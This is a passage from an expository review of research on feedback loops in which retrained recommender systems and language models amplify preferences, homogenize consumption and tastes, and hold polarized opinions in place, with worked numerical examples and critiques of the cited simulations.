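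Jiang and colleagues also tried their models on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and got inconclusive results that depended on how they measured interest.

### A recommender that always underestimates

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that Jiang and colleagues' theory includes no real recommender and treats items as unrelated, so that liking one film reveals nothing about similar films. They analyse *matrix factorization*, a standard method that describes each user by a short vector u and each item by a vector x of the same length. The item's score is s = u·x, and the predicted probability that the user will like it is σ(s). The recommender picks items with probability proportional to exp(βs). After each round, it adjusts u to fit the user's reactions better but keeps the item vectors fixed.

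Their users are slightly more extreme than the recommender predicts. The actual probability of liking an item is

σ(s) + γ · α · r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²).

Here γ, between 0 and 1, measures how impressionable the user is. The factor α is the room left before the probability reaches its limit, 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones. Kalimeris and colleagues call r the *drift function*. It is positive when s is positive and negative when s is negative, and it fades for high scores in either direction because people with firm opinions have little left to reinforce. With γ = 0.5, the formula gives:

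| Score | Predicted probability of liking | Actual probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.794 | 0.171 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.846 | 0.115 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.886 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.00002 |

When the recommender's score underestimates the user's liking, retraining raises the score. But the user's behaviour moves with the score, so the new score is also too low and the next round raises it again.

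The proof that this never stops is short. Averaged over the random choice of items and reactions, one round of learning changes the user vector to

uₜ₊₁ = (I + Σ cₓ x xᵀ) uₜ,

where I is the identity matrix, the sum runs over all items, and every cₓ is positive. Each item's term pushes u further toward x if the score is positive and further away if it is negative. If the items are varied enough for their vectors to span the whole feature space, every eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets is above 1, so u gets longer at every round unless it is zero. Zero is therefore the only fixed point, and it isn't attracting. A user vector of zero means that the recommender predicts a 50% chance of liking for everything and picks items uniformly at random. The slightest leaning in any direction starts the growth. (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021), in *When do recommender systems amplify user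 preferences?*, a summary for a general audience, write that no fixed point exists, which is a looser statement of the same result.)

A longer vector doesn't necessarily make every score more extreme. Kalimeris and colleagues have a lemma that every score does become more extreme, but its proof only works if there are as many features as items, and real catalogues have far more items. The evidence for the general case comes from their simulations, which used 15 features and either 100,000 artificial items or vectors fitted to film ratings from MovieLens and song ratings from Yahoo. In all of them, the average probability of liking an item moved toward 1 for items with positive scores and toward 0 for the rest. Recommendations became concentrated on items that resembled the user's initial vector, especially when β was high. The most impressionable users moved furthest.

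They also simulated a catalogue in which a small proportion of the items were of a problematic type that the user leaned toward. These items' share of recommendations kept rising even when they made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. The recommender first moved toward ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones, and from there reached the problematic ones themselves.

### A runaway loop can look settled

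Kalimeris and colleagues consider an attracting fixed point the best outcome because reinforcement has stopped there, and they take its absence as a sign of echo chambers. This seems to conflict with the two-video example, where "always show A" was a fixed point and the problem was that it kept the user's new taste in place.

The size of the updates mostly resolves the conflict. The following figures are inferred from Kalimeris and colleagues' equations, not results they state. For one item and one feature, with γ = 0.5 and the learning rate of 1 that they use in their main simulations, a score that starts at 0.5 reaches 2 after about fifty rounds, and the actual probability of liking the item rises from 79% to 89%. Getting from 2 to 3 takes more than seven thousand rounds and raises the probability to 95%. By then each round changes the score by about 0.00002. The score has no upper limit,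 so strictly speaking the system never settles, but an engineer comparing this week's model with last week's would see no difference.

The same thing happens in Jiang and colleagues' simulation. A user's interest in an item with δ near 0.01 that they see at every step can grow from 1 to about 50, but the probability of a click is already over 99% at 5, so any growth beyond that is invisible in the click log. Jiang and colleagues note that their results also hold when interest is measured on a bounded scale. Degeneracy then means approaching one end of the scale, and an interest that approaches an end for good is converging.

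Matrix factorization usually includes a penalty on long vectors to prevent overfitting, and adding a small one can turn the runaway loop into one with attracting fixed points. With a penalty of (λ/2)s² and λ = 0.01 in the one-item example, the score of a user who starts with a slight liking stops growing at 1.70, where the user likes the item 86% of the time. A user who starts with a slight dislike ends up at −1.70 and likes it 14% of the time. Zero still repels, as the middle point did in the S-shaped forecasting example. Retraining therefore drives two almost indifferent users far apart if they start on opposite sides of zero, and then keeps them there.

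A heavy penalty, with λ above about 0.58, makes zero attracting. That stops the amplification, but the recommender then predicts 50% whatever the user's leanings. Anagnostides and colleagues warn more generally that regularizing strongly enough to force convergence can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

### The Facebook experiment

Kalimeris and colleagues, three of whom worked at Facebook, also tested a correction on one of the company's video recommenders. They used a classifier to find users for whom more than 25% of the videos they saw over a week contained borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allowed. For about 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for three weeks. A control group of the same size kept the usual ranking.

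The two groups saw about the same amount of borderline content at the start, and the treated group then saw progressively less of it. The treated users' overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%. The paper gives no confidence interval for this figure.

If the increase is real, the uncorrected ranking got less interaction from these users than it could have. Maximizing engagement therefore didn't require showing them so many borderline videos, and a recommender can keep supplying a type of content that lowers the metrics the company tracks. Retraining the recommender on its own logs might never reveal this error, because logs gathered under the usual ranking don't show how much these users would have interacted if they had consistently been shown far fewer borderline videos.

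The experiment doesn't show that the recommender created a taste for borderline videos, because Kalimeris and colleagues measured exposure and interactions but not preferences. The treated users may have wanted the videos from the beginning, or may never have liked them much. Some of the increase could also come from a difference in how people behave publicly, since they may watch such videos without wanting to be seen liking or commenting on them. A rise in interactions also doesn't establish that users were better off, because engagement is a poor measure of welfare. The result concerns heavily exposed users over three weeks, so it can't be extended to everyone on the platform.

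Kalimeris and colleagues tested changes to how a recommender learns only in simulation, because such changes are harder to test in production. Learning rates that declined over time slowed the growth of the user vector and kept recommendations more varied. In their model, this delays amplification, but zero remains the only fixed point.

### Users who are pulled back

All of these runaway results assume that nothing returns users to where they started. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) assume instead that each user has an inherent profile u₀, and that each new profile is a weighted average of u₀, the current profile and the item the user has just chosen. They prove that for any fixed recommendation policy, the profile converges to a single resting point from any start, provided the item vectors are short enough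 that small changes in the profile have only small effects on choices. The proof uses the same contraction argument as the convergence theorem for retraining.

These users settle, but not necessarily in a good state. Chee and colleagues simulated 100 users with profiles fitted to film ratings and counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any category. The recommender never showed harmful films, but users could find them on their own. Among action films, users who had settled chose a harmful one 16.2% of the time under random recommendations, 7.1% under the policy that was best for their initial profiles, and 5.5% under a policy that accounted for changes in their profiles.

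A pull toward users' inner beliefs may not be enough if the recommender adjusts to every change in their opinions. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, model people whose opinions depend on their inner beliefs, their neighbours and what the recommender shows them. Without the recommender's influence, these opinions always settle. The recommender plans over an unlimited future. It is rewarded for matching people's current opinions, a proxy for engagement, and penalized for polarization, for moving opinions away from where they would have settled, for pushing hard, and for mismatches between what it shows and what people think.

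If the reward is too large relative to the penalties, the policy that is optimal by this measure can let some opinions grow without limit, and in some cases no optimal policy exists. If the weights on polarization and on distance from the natural resting point add up to 1, and the weights on effort and mismatch are 1 each, Mariano and Frasca's condition for a well-behaved system holds only if the weight on engagement is below 2. This recommender plans ahead, unlike a myopic learner that retrains on last week's clicks, but the example shows that the loop can be unstable even when the users are stable.

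### When there is nothing to settle on

Retraining can also go back and forth without settling. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which no stable model exists. Farina and Perdomo return to it and connect it with public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In an extreme case, every student who gets help graduates and every student who doesn't drops out. If the school helps only when the forecast is at or below ½, everyone graduates after a low forecast and nobody does after a high one, so no forecast matches the outcome it leads to. A school that retrains on the latest year's data will forecast 0, then 1, then 0 again, and will be completely wrong every year.

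The cause is the jump at the cutoff. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists if the parameters have a limited range, the loss is convex and continuous, and the data respond to the model without jumps, even if they respond strongly. Retraining may still not reach it. In another of their examples, the only stable point is 0, but retraining from any other starting point alternates between 1 and −1 forever. This happens because the loss is linear in the model's parameter, so the best fit is always at one end of the allowed range.

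Farina and Perdomo's theorem on mixtures of models applies even where a small change in the model causes a sudden change in users' responses. For a deterministic no-regret algorithm with bounded losses, the mixture of the T models deployed so far is, in expectation, stable up to an error of the algorithm's regret divided by T. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. Retraining is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex with bounded gradients and each model is fitted to the whole history instead of the latest batch.

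In the school example, retraining on the whole history moves the forecasts toward ½. The theorem bounds the error after T rounds by (log T + 1)/T, which is about 0.06 after 100 rounds. The average squared error falls from 1 toward ¼, the lowest any forecast can achieve here. But the students' situation has not settled, since the forecasts stay close to the cutoff and about half of the cohorts still get no help and drop out.

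Farina and Perdomo extend the theorem to people whose behaviour depends on every model they have encountered, again without restricting how they respond. A sequence of models counts as stable here if no single fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that arose. They think this explains why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops. But the result rules out only loops in which the learner keeps finding that another model would have done better, and it does not limit how far users move. The theorem also applies to Kalimeris and colleagues' recommender if we cap the length of the user vector and lower the recommender's learning rate on the schedule the theorem requires. The mixture of its models then becomes approximately stable, while the user vector still grows until it reaches the cap.

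## Do retrained recommenders make people's tastes more alike?

The loops described so far involved a single user, but a real recommender learns from all its users at once, so it can also change how similar they are to one another. *Homogenization* is growing similarity between different users' consumption or tastes. Consumption can become more similar even when tastes don't change. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) shows this with two film fans, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the recommender starts by showing both of them a drama, and both rate it highly. After retraining on those ratings, it shows them more dramas, which they also rate highly. It never collects the ratings that would tell the two apart, so recommending dramas to both continues to fit the data those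 recommendations produce.

### Training once and training repeatedly

Much of the later work builds on a simulation in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018). In the simulation, 100 users each consume one item per step, and ten new items arrive at every step. Each user has a fixed utility between 0 and 1 for each item, and knows about 98% of it in advance. The user picks the item with the highest value of known utility × n^(−0.8), where n is the item's position in the recommended list, and never consumes the same item twice.

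The users' ignorance probably matters little here. The known share hardly varies from item to item (standard deviation about 0.3 percentage points), so users can rank items almost perfectly. Position matters far more, since an item in first place beats one in tenth place unless the user expects to like the tenth item more than six times as much.

Chaney and colleagues compared recommenders based on popularity, item content, social networks and matrix factorization with a random one and an ideal one based on users' true utilities. They paired each user with the most similar other user by the recommender's measure, and computed the pair's *Jaccard index*, the number of items both had consumed divided by the number that at least one had consumed. People with similar tastes should consume similar things, so to count only the excess similarity as a problem, they subtracted the index the same pair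 would have had under the ideal recommender.

In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 steps, and then ran for 50 more. Users became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. In the other version, the recommenders trained after ten steps and again at each of the remaining 90. Every recommender except the random one pushed similarity above that level, and similarity kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Pairing users at random gave the same result, and the effect was largest under the popularity recommender and smallest under the content-based one.

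Some users lost more utility than others, relative to what the ideal recommender would have given them, and those who lost more tended to have become more like their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may lose the most because a model with few dimensions describes them badly. That is plausible, but the pattern is a correlation among simulated users, and a bad description of a user's tastes could cause both the low utility and the similarity.

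Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the experiment in *T-RECS*, a software package for simulating recommenders, using the published description but not the original code. They ran 400 trials of each recommender in each version, instead of the original ten. They again found mild homogenization after a single training and much more with repeated training, though their figures didn't match the original ones exactly. A programming error is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result, but the replication kept the original assumptions about users, so it didn't test them.

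The comparison between training once and training repeatedly also has a weakness that the replication couldn't remove. A recommender that trains once can only recommend items from the first 50 steps. Since users never repeat an item, they use up the best of these and turn to the new items, which the platform mixes in at random. This could make their consumption less alike even if learning from feedback had no effect.

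### How much of it comes from feedback?

Krauth and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by retraining two copies of the same matrix factorization recommender at every step. One copy learned from ratings of the items it had recommended, and the other from ratings of items drawn at random. Both recommended what they predicted users would like, so any difference between them must come from their training data. Krauth and colleagues measured how much users' recommendations overlapped, again relative to a perfect recommender, and averaged the results over ten runs.

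In an environment built from MovieLens ratings, feedback made recommendations more alike. In a version of Chaney and colleagues' environment, which researchers had used to show that feedback causes homogenization, feedback reduced it. The copy of the recommender that learned from random data homogenized more than the copy that learned from feedback.

Krauth and colleagues conclude that the amount of data and a model's inductive bias (the assumptions it uses to fill gaps in the data) can matter more than feedback. Matrix factorization models everyone's ratings with the same few features, so it produces some similarity however the ratings are collected. This explains why homogenization can persist without feedback, but not why removing feedback would increase it. One possibility, which they don't test, is that ratings from all over the catalogue make it easier to find items with wide appeal,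 which the recommender then shows to everyone. A recommender trained only on ratings of its own recommendations may miss those items and keep users apart by sticking with whatever each of them happened to get early on.

Their proposed correction, *causal adjustment for feedback loops* (CAFL), gives a rating more weight the less likely the recommender was to show the item. A rating of a rare science fiction film therefore counts for much more than a rating of a drama that the recommender was almost certain to show. Under the method's assumptions, the weighted training objective equals, on average, the objective that feedback-free data would give. CAFL improved predictions in both environments. It reduced homogenization in the MovieLens environment but increased it in the other, where it behaved much like training on random data. In an earlier preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that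 weighting reduced homogenization and raised utility. The two tests used different weights, and one measured the items users chose while the other measured the items the recommender showed them.

The basic version of CAFL assumes that a user's response to an item stays the same over time, so it can correct a misleading record of fixed tastes. But if months of dramas have made both film fans like drama more, their high ratings are accurate, and reweighting those ratings won't restore the earlier difference in their tastes. Krauth and colleagues suggest combining CAFL with a model of changing tastes, but they don't test this.

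### Varied baskets and similar shoppers

Each person's consumption can become more varied whether or not people's consumption becomes more alike. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, studied both changes with purchase histories that Amazon customers had volunteered. They kept 2,191 customers and 1,561 product categories, started from six months of real purchases, and simulated the next 24 months. The simulated customers shopped on the same days as the real ones and bought the same number of items.

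The adoption rate was the chance that a purchase came from the recommender's list of 20 categories. Otherwise, the customer chose from a mix of 40% bestsellers, 40% categories they had bought before and 20% categories new to them. Seven recommenders retrained every month.

Barlacchi and colleagues measured diversity with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over categories and approaches 1 when nearly all purchases fall in a few categories. They computed one coefficient for each customer, over the categories that customer had bought, and one for the whole shop. They measured similarity with the average Jaccard index over all pairs of customers.

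As adoption rose from none to full, the average individual Gini coefficient fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender, so individual baskets became more varied. Purchases across the whole shop became less varied for six of the seven recommenders. At one extreme was LightGCN, which passes information along the network of customers and their purchases. Collective diversity fell by 28% under it, and the similarity between customers rose by 110%. At the other was NeuMF, a neural version of matrix factorization, which left collective diversity near its original level and reduced similarity by 33%. MultiVAE also made customers much more alike, BPR and SpectralCF made them moderately more alike, and Item-KNN made them slightly less alike.

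An example shows how each shopper's basket can become more varied while the shop's total sales become less varied. Four shoppers make ten purchases each in a shop with ten categories. Each shopper buys from a different favourite category eight times. For the other two purchases, two of the shoppers buy coffee and two buy vitamins. Nobody buys from the remaining four categories, which are niche products. Two possible recommenders would each change every basket to four purchases of the favourite, three of the shopper's usual second category, and three of something new. The first suggests whichever of coffee and vitamins the shopper wasn't buying, and the second suggests a different niche product to each shopper.

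| | Individual Gini | Collective Gini | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Coffee or vitamins added | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| A different niche product added | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Both recommenders make individual baskets more varied by the same amount. The first makes the shoppers much more alike because they buy the same new items, while the second makes them less alike. We therefore can't infer from an increase in individual diversity whether shoppers have become more or less alike.

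LightGCN resembled the first recommender. At full adoption, it recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and less popular categories stopped gaining buyers. NeuMF increased sales throughout the catalogue, though most of the extra sales in niche categories went to people who had bought from them before. It was also the most accurate of the seven. Accuracy sped up the drift to extremes in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, but it may have helped here, because predicting people's purchases well requires telling them apart.

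The individual results need careful reading because the Gini coefficient measures how evenly someone's purchases are spread over the categories they have bought, not how many categories there are. A shopper who buys only coffee scores 0, the most "diverse" score possible. Barlacchi and colleagues write that the rise in individual diversity mostly reflects repeated purchases of a few popular items. The rise also came from medium and heavy buyers, while the baskets of the lightest tenth hardly changed. Two people who buy completely different coffees also count as alike when the data record only the category.

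Experiments with real shoppers offer some support. Barlacchi and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Lee and Hosanagar on an online retail platform, where recommendations based on other customers' purchases increased individual diversity but reduced collective diversity. They also cite studies of Spotify in which recommendations reduced the diversity of individual listening, so the increase in individual diversity may not hold for music.

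### The 2026 revision

The same team revised its conclusion a few months later. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated eight recommenders with 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners from the music service Last.fm. When they compared adoption rates at the end of the 24 months, higher adoption again went with more evenly spread individual consumption, mildly on Amazon and strongly on Last.fm. But when they held adoption fixed and followed users over time, individual diversity fell under every recommender on both platforms, so they call the earlier gain "illusory".

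That seems too strong. Diversity fell over time at every adoption rate tested, including zero. With zero adoption, nobody takes recommendations, so the decline there must come from how the simulated users choose on their own. They draw 40% of their options from their own past purchases, which makes repetition likely. At any given date, consumption is still less narrow with the recommender than without it, and that comparison is the one that isolates the recommender's effect.

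This gain may still be of limited value. On Last.fm, SpectralCF made individuals' listening more even across artists, but most artists gained no new listeners. Barlacchi and colleagues interpret this as people redistributing their attention among artists they already knew rather than exploring new ones.

The effect on similarity depended on the platform. On Amazon, customers were more than twice as similar with full adoption as with no adoption under three of the recommenders. On Last.fm, where users had over six times as many items to choose from, the largest increase was about 15%, and similarity fell very slightly over time. Under SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient on Amazon rose from 0.71 without adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In one comparison, raising the adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee purchases by 36% and reduced electrical outlet purchases by 86%.

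The growth in concentration slowed over the 24 months, which Barlacchi and colleagues take as a sign that the system was approaching saturation. But the Gini coefficient can't exceed 1, so its growth has to slow eventually whether or not the recommender has settled. They don't report checking whether retraining returned the same model, which they would have had to do to find a performatively stable point.

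### Tastes or records of tastes?

A recommender's record of a person can change while the person doesn't, as happened to the two film fans. This matters for entrenchment because showing people something different will reveal remaining differences in taste if only the records have converged, but not if the tastes have too.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, say explicitly that they studied the system's record of users' tastes. They started from a million MovieLens ratings by 4,331 men and 1,709 women and ran three recommenders for 20 rounds. In each round, the recommender retrained, each user picked a film from its list, and the simulation added that film to the user's profile with an estimated rating.

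Popular films took up a growing share of the recommendations, and fewer different films were recommended overall. Men's and women's profiles became much more similar in their mix of genres. Men had supplied three quarters of the ratings, so their viewing dominated what the recommenders learned. Women's profiles moved toward the genre mix of the initial population, while men's moved slightly away from it. Individual women's profiles also moved further from their starting points than men's did.

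The simulated users chose films only by their position in the list, so someone who had never watched a war film would accept one as readily as a fan would. The estimated rating depended on the user's and the film's average ratings plus some noise, but not on genre. The users' profiles became more alike because their recommendations did. Mansoury and colleagues note that the shift is in how the system represents users' preferences, not in their "intrinsic preferences", and that later recommendations may therefore not match what users really want.

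Most of the other simulations also leave tastes alone:

| Study | Can tastes change? | What was compared | Course over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | No | Items consumed | Similarity grew with repeated training |
| Krauth and colleagues | No | Items recommended | Differed by environment |
| Mansoury and colleagues | Users have no tastes apart from their records | Genres in profiles | Men and women converged over 20 rounds |
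| Barlacchi and colleagues, 2025 | No, but past purchases shape later choices | Categories bought | Steady growth under LightGCN, none under NeuMF |
| Barlacchi and colleagues, 2026 | No, but past consumption shapes later choices | Categories or artists | Slowing growth on Amazon, little change on Last.fm |

The two Barlacchi studies come closest to describing a lasting effect on people. Once a customer has bought from a category on the recommender's suggestion, that category can later appear among their options when they choose without the recommender. This resembles forming a habit, though it doesn't depend on how much the customer likes the category.

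None of the five studies shows a fixed point; they show only trends. Tastes converge among Carroll and colleagues' simulated users. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, showing everyone the same item would eventually align the tastes of all who liked it even slightly. But both models assume that exposure changes tastes.

The studies are hard to compare because they measure different things. Lucherini and colleagues surveyed 15 simulations of recommenders and similar systems and found that 12 ran on custom software and that their measures had little in common. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021), a critique of this kind of research, argues that this variety and poorly documented methods limit how far researchers can interpret, generalize or replicate the results.

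### Language models that learn from their users

Language models can also learn from people they have influenced. Most users of a chatbot share the same model, whereas a recommender usually personalizes its output. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews evidence that language models produce less varied text than people do and that using them makes people's own output more alike. It infers that a feedback loop may be emerging. It also attributes the models' limited variety mainly to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Models could therefore make people more alike even if they never learned from their users.

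In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop can entrench false beliefs in a whole population. In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one language model estimate an unknown number. Each person makes a noisy private measurement at every step. The language model combines everyone's beliefs, each weighted by λ₁, into one estimate. Each person then combines that estimate, weighted by λ₂, with their own measurements. People mistakenly treat the language model's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it earlier.

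Each trip from the people to the language model and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 people and λ₁ and λ₂ both at 0.11, the factor is 1.21, so after 20 trips the first measurements count about 45 times as much as a new one. Their errors then dominate, and the group becomes increasingly confident in a number that is almost certainly wrong. With λ₁ and λ₂ both at 0.09, the factor is 0.81, so old evidence fades and the group finds the truth. Qiu and colleagues prove that the threshold between these two outcomes is a factor of exactly 1.

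The model produces real changes in belief and a resting point that depends on chance events at the start. The trust weight needed for lock-in depends on the size of the group, so the seemingly low value of just above 0.1 applies only to the group size modeled. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust each opinion less as the group grows, which could keep the factor below 1. The model also leaves out fact-checking and other sources of knowledge that don't come from users, which would work against lock-in.

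They then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each simulated person held a view on a topic from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView and repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model given everyone's views. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. The result held in eight runs, but the simulation doesn't include retraining, and the instructions specified how much the simulated people should trust the authority. The simulation shows how a language model behaves when playing people in this situation, and real people may be more stubborn.

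The third part of the study uses WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 real conversations that 167,000 people had over a year with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts from users' messages, arranged them in a tree, and counted a set of messages as more diverse if its concepts came from distant branches. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. If retrained models narrow users' thinking, the trend in diversity should bend downward when a new version replaces an old one.

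The main measure showed a negative effect on diversity at all three testable GPT version changes, though other measures gave weaker results for one of them. Overall trends were also mixed, as the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. In a regression that followed the most active 1% of users, all six estimates of the effect of version changes were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

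Qiu and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The evidence covers only three dates, and something else may have changed at the same time. A new version might attract different requests because it is better at different things. The messages also record what people asked about, which may not reflect what they believe. And the data can't show whether the new versions had learned narrower views from earlier users, which would make this performative feedback rather than just influence.

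### Sharing a model or retraining it

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) separates the effect of sharing a language model from the effect of retraining it. It describes a writer's style as a set of proportions, such as the share of long and short sentences. Each writer has a preferred style r, and the language model has a style q. At every step, the writer's actual style moves part of the way toward (1 − λ)r + λq, where λ measures the pressure to conform. When the model retrains, its style moves part of the way toward the average of what the writers now produce.

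They prove that this process converges whenever λ is below 1 and retraining gives at least some weight to the new text. Suppose that writer A prefers 20% long sentences, writer B prefers 60%, and λ is ½. A language model that never retrains uses 80%. The formulas give these resting points:

| Language model | Writer A | Writer B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Shared, never retrained | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
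| Shared, retrained on both writers | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Personalized, two thirds of feedback from the writer's own text | 25% | 55% | 30 points |

Sharing the model halves the gap between the two writers. Retraining it moves both writers toward their own average of 40% instead of the model's original 80%, but doesn't change the gap any further. The same holds for any number of writers who feel equal pressure to conform. If the pressure differs between writers, retraining can also change the gaps, and in the baseline simulation by Thejaswi and colleagues it left less diversity than a fixed model did.

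In simulations with 100 writers and ten features of style, writers differed more from one another when each personal model learned only from its own writer. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between writers, which is 0 when two styles are identical, was 0.171 in that case and 0.057 when every personal model learned from the whole population. The parameters don't come from data on real writers, so these figures indicate the direction of the effect but don't predict its size.

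The retrained model and the writers' styles form a fixed point, in which the model matches the text it helped produce. But the shift lasts only while people use the model, because each writer's preferred style never changes. If A and B stopped using the model, they would drift back to 20% and 60%.

The outcome would be quite different if people came to prefer the way they had been writing. Suppose that at each step, a writer's preferred style moves a tenth of the way toward their actual style, and that the actual style adjusts quickly. With λ at ½ and a shared model, the gap between A's and B's preferences then shrinks by about 5% per step, and eventually they want to write the same way. Removing the model then would not bring back their earlier differences. Thejaswi and colleagues call for studies that follow writers over time under fixed, retrained and personalized assistance. Such a study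 would also have to look at how people write after the assistance ends to tell whether their preferences had changed.

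## Do retrained systems hold polarized beliefs in place?

Two writers who share a language model drift toward each other, but a personalized news feed can separate people who began with the same opinion. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models this separation with one reader, one issue and two kinds of article.

### One reader, two kinds of article

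The reader's opinion lies between −1 (firmly against a proposed law, say) and +1 (firmly for it). Every article is either fully against (−1) or fully for (+1). After each article, the opinion becomes a weighted sum:

new opinion = α × prejudice + β × current opinion + γ × article.

The weights add up to 1. The prejudice is the reader's initial opinion and stays fixed. The reader clicks on an article with probability ½ + ½ × opinion × article, so a reader whose opinion is 0.2 clicks on 60% of the articles for the law and 40% of those against it.

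The recommender has no access to opinions. For each side, it tracks the share of shown articles that got a click, and it updates this share after every article. It shows an article from the side with the higher share with probability 1 − ε and from the other side with probability ε.

Let the weights be 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, with ε = 0.05. While the "for" side is ahead, 95% of the articles are +1 and 5% are −1, so they average 0.9. The reader's average opinion settles where the update leaves it unchanged, at (prejudice + 0.9)/2. If the "against" side is ahead, the average opinion settles at (prejudice − 0.9)/2. Both values match the general formulas Rossi and colleagues derive.

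| Prejudice | Side shown 95% of the time | Resting opinion | Clicks on "for" articles | Clicks on "against" articles | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | For | +0.45 | 72.5% | 27.5% | 70% |
| 0 | Against | −0.45 | 27.5% | 72.5% | 70% |
| −0.5 | For | +0.20 | 60% | 40% | 59% |
| −0.5 | Against | −0.70 | 15% | 85% | 81.5% |
| −0.5 | Neither (random feed) | −0.25 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 50% |

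In each of the first four rows, the side that the recommender mostly shows also has the higher click share. Retraining on the clicks would therefore keep the recommender on whichever side it already favors, so both policies are performatively stable. This holds for any prejudice between −0.9 and 0.9. A reader who started at −0.95 would stay slightly below zero even if 95% of the articles shown were "for", so retraining would eventually switch the recommender to showing mostly "against" articles.

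The reader in the third row began moderately against the law and now leans slightly for it. The recommender gets clicks on 59% of its articles. The opposite policy would have got 81.5%, but the recommender's log doesn't show this because the reader now prefers "for" articles.

A lucky start is enough to produce this outcome. The recommender begins by showing one article from each side. A reader at −0.5 has about a 7% chance of clicking the "for" article and ignoring the other. The click rates are then 100% for "for" articles and 0% for "against" articles, so the recommender switches to showing mostly "for" articles. After five or six more of them, the average opinion crosses zero. An "against" article could interrupt this process, but about three times out of four none appears before the average crosses zero. After that, "for" articles are the better choice.

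Rossi and colleagues checked their formulas with simulations. With weights of 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15, they ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 articles for each of 21 prejudices. The readers' average opinions fell into two bands close to the two predicted values, whereas random recommendations produced only one band. In some runs the recommender favoured one side early on and later switched to the other. With weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the formulas allow both outcomes only for prejudices between −0.45 and 0.45, and simulations of 5,000 articles matched this closely.

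Neutral readers ended up on each side about half the time. A thousand people with no opinion on the law would therefore split into two camps of about 500, at +0.45 and −0.45, and only chance events in their first few clicks would determine which camp each person joined.

More randomness in the recommendations makes opinions milder but lowers the click rate. If ε rises from 0.05 to 0.25, a neutral reader ends up at 0.25 instead of 0.45, and the click rate falls from 70% to 56%. The shift in opinion would shrink by less than half, while the company would lose more than two thirds of the clicks that personalization adds over a random feed.

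### What the result depends on

All the articles in this model are extreme, so a neutral reader who sees only one side's articles necessarily becomes more extreme. Friends, other news sources and events have no influence. Every headline moves the reader toward the side it favors, whether or not they click on it. Rossi and colleagues regard this last assumption as conservative. Under it, a balanced feed leaves a neutral reader neutral, and they expect that a reader influenced only by clicked articles would become more biased.

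The permanent prejudice matters most for entrenchment. If the recommender switched to a random feed, the reader held at +0.2 would move back toward −0.25, closing a fifth of the remaining gap with each article. On average, they would be against the law again after three articles. The feed holds this belief in place only while it keeps pushing the reader toward it. The model is therefore easy to test in principle, because changing the feed should change the opinion quickly.

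### Adding a neutral option

In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, Davidson and Ye (2025) extended the model to 500 simulated people scrolling through short videos, and ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps. People watch more of a video the more its stance agrees with theirs, and it moves their opinion in proportion to how much they watch. They have no friends or followers and affect one another only through popularity, because the recommender usually bases half of a video's score on the person's own history and half on everyone's recent likes.

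When the only stances were −1 and +1, the population split toward the two extremes. With one neutral stance added, the neutral video went viral and people's opinions gathered around it. Polarization also fell with up to nine stances. With eleven or more, most people could find something close to their own view, and the distribution of opinions hardly changed.

Polarization rose when the recommender relied mostly on each person's own history and fell when it relied mostly on popularity. A recommender that nearly always picked the highest-scoring video polarized an initially neutral population, even with 21 stances available, while an already split population became slightly less polarized.

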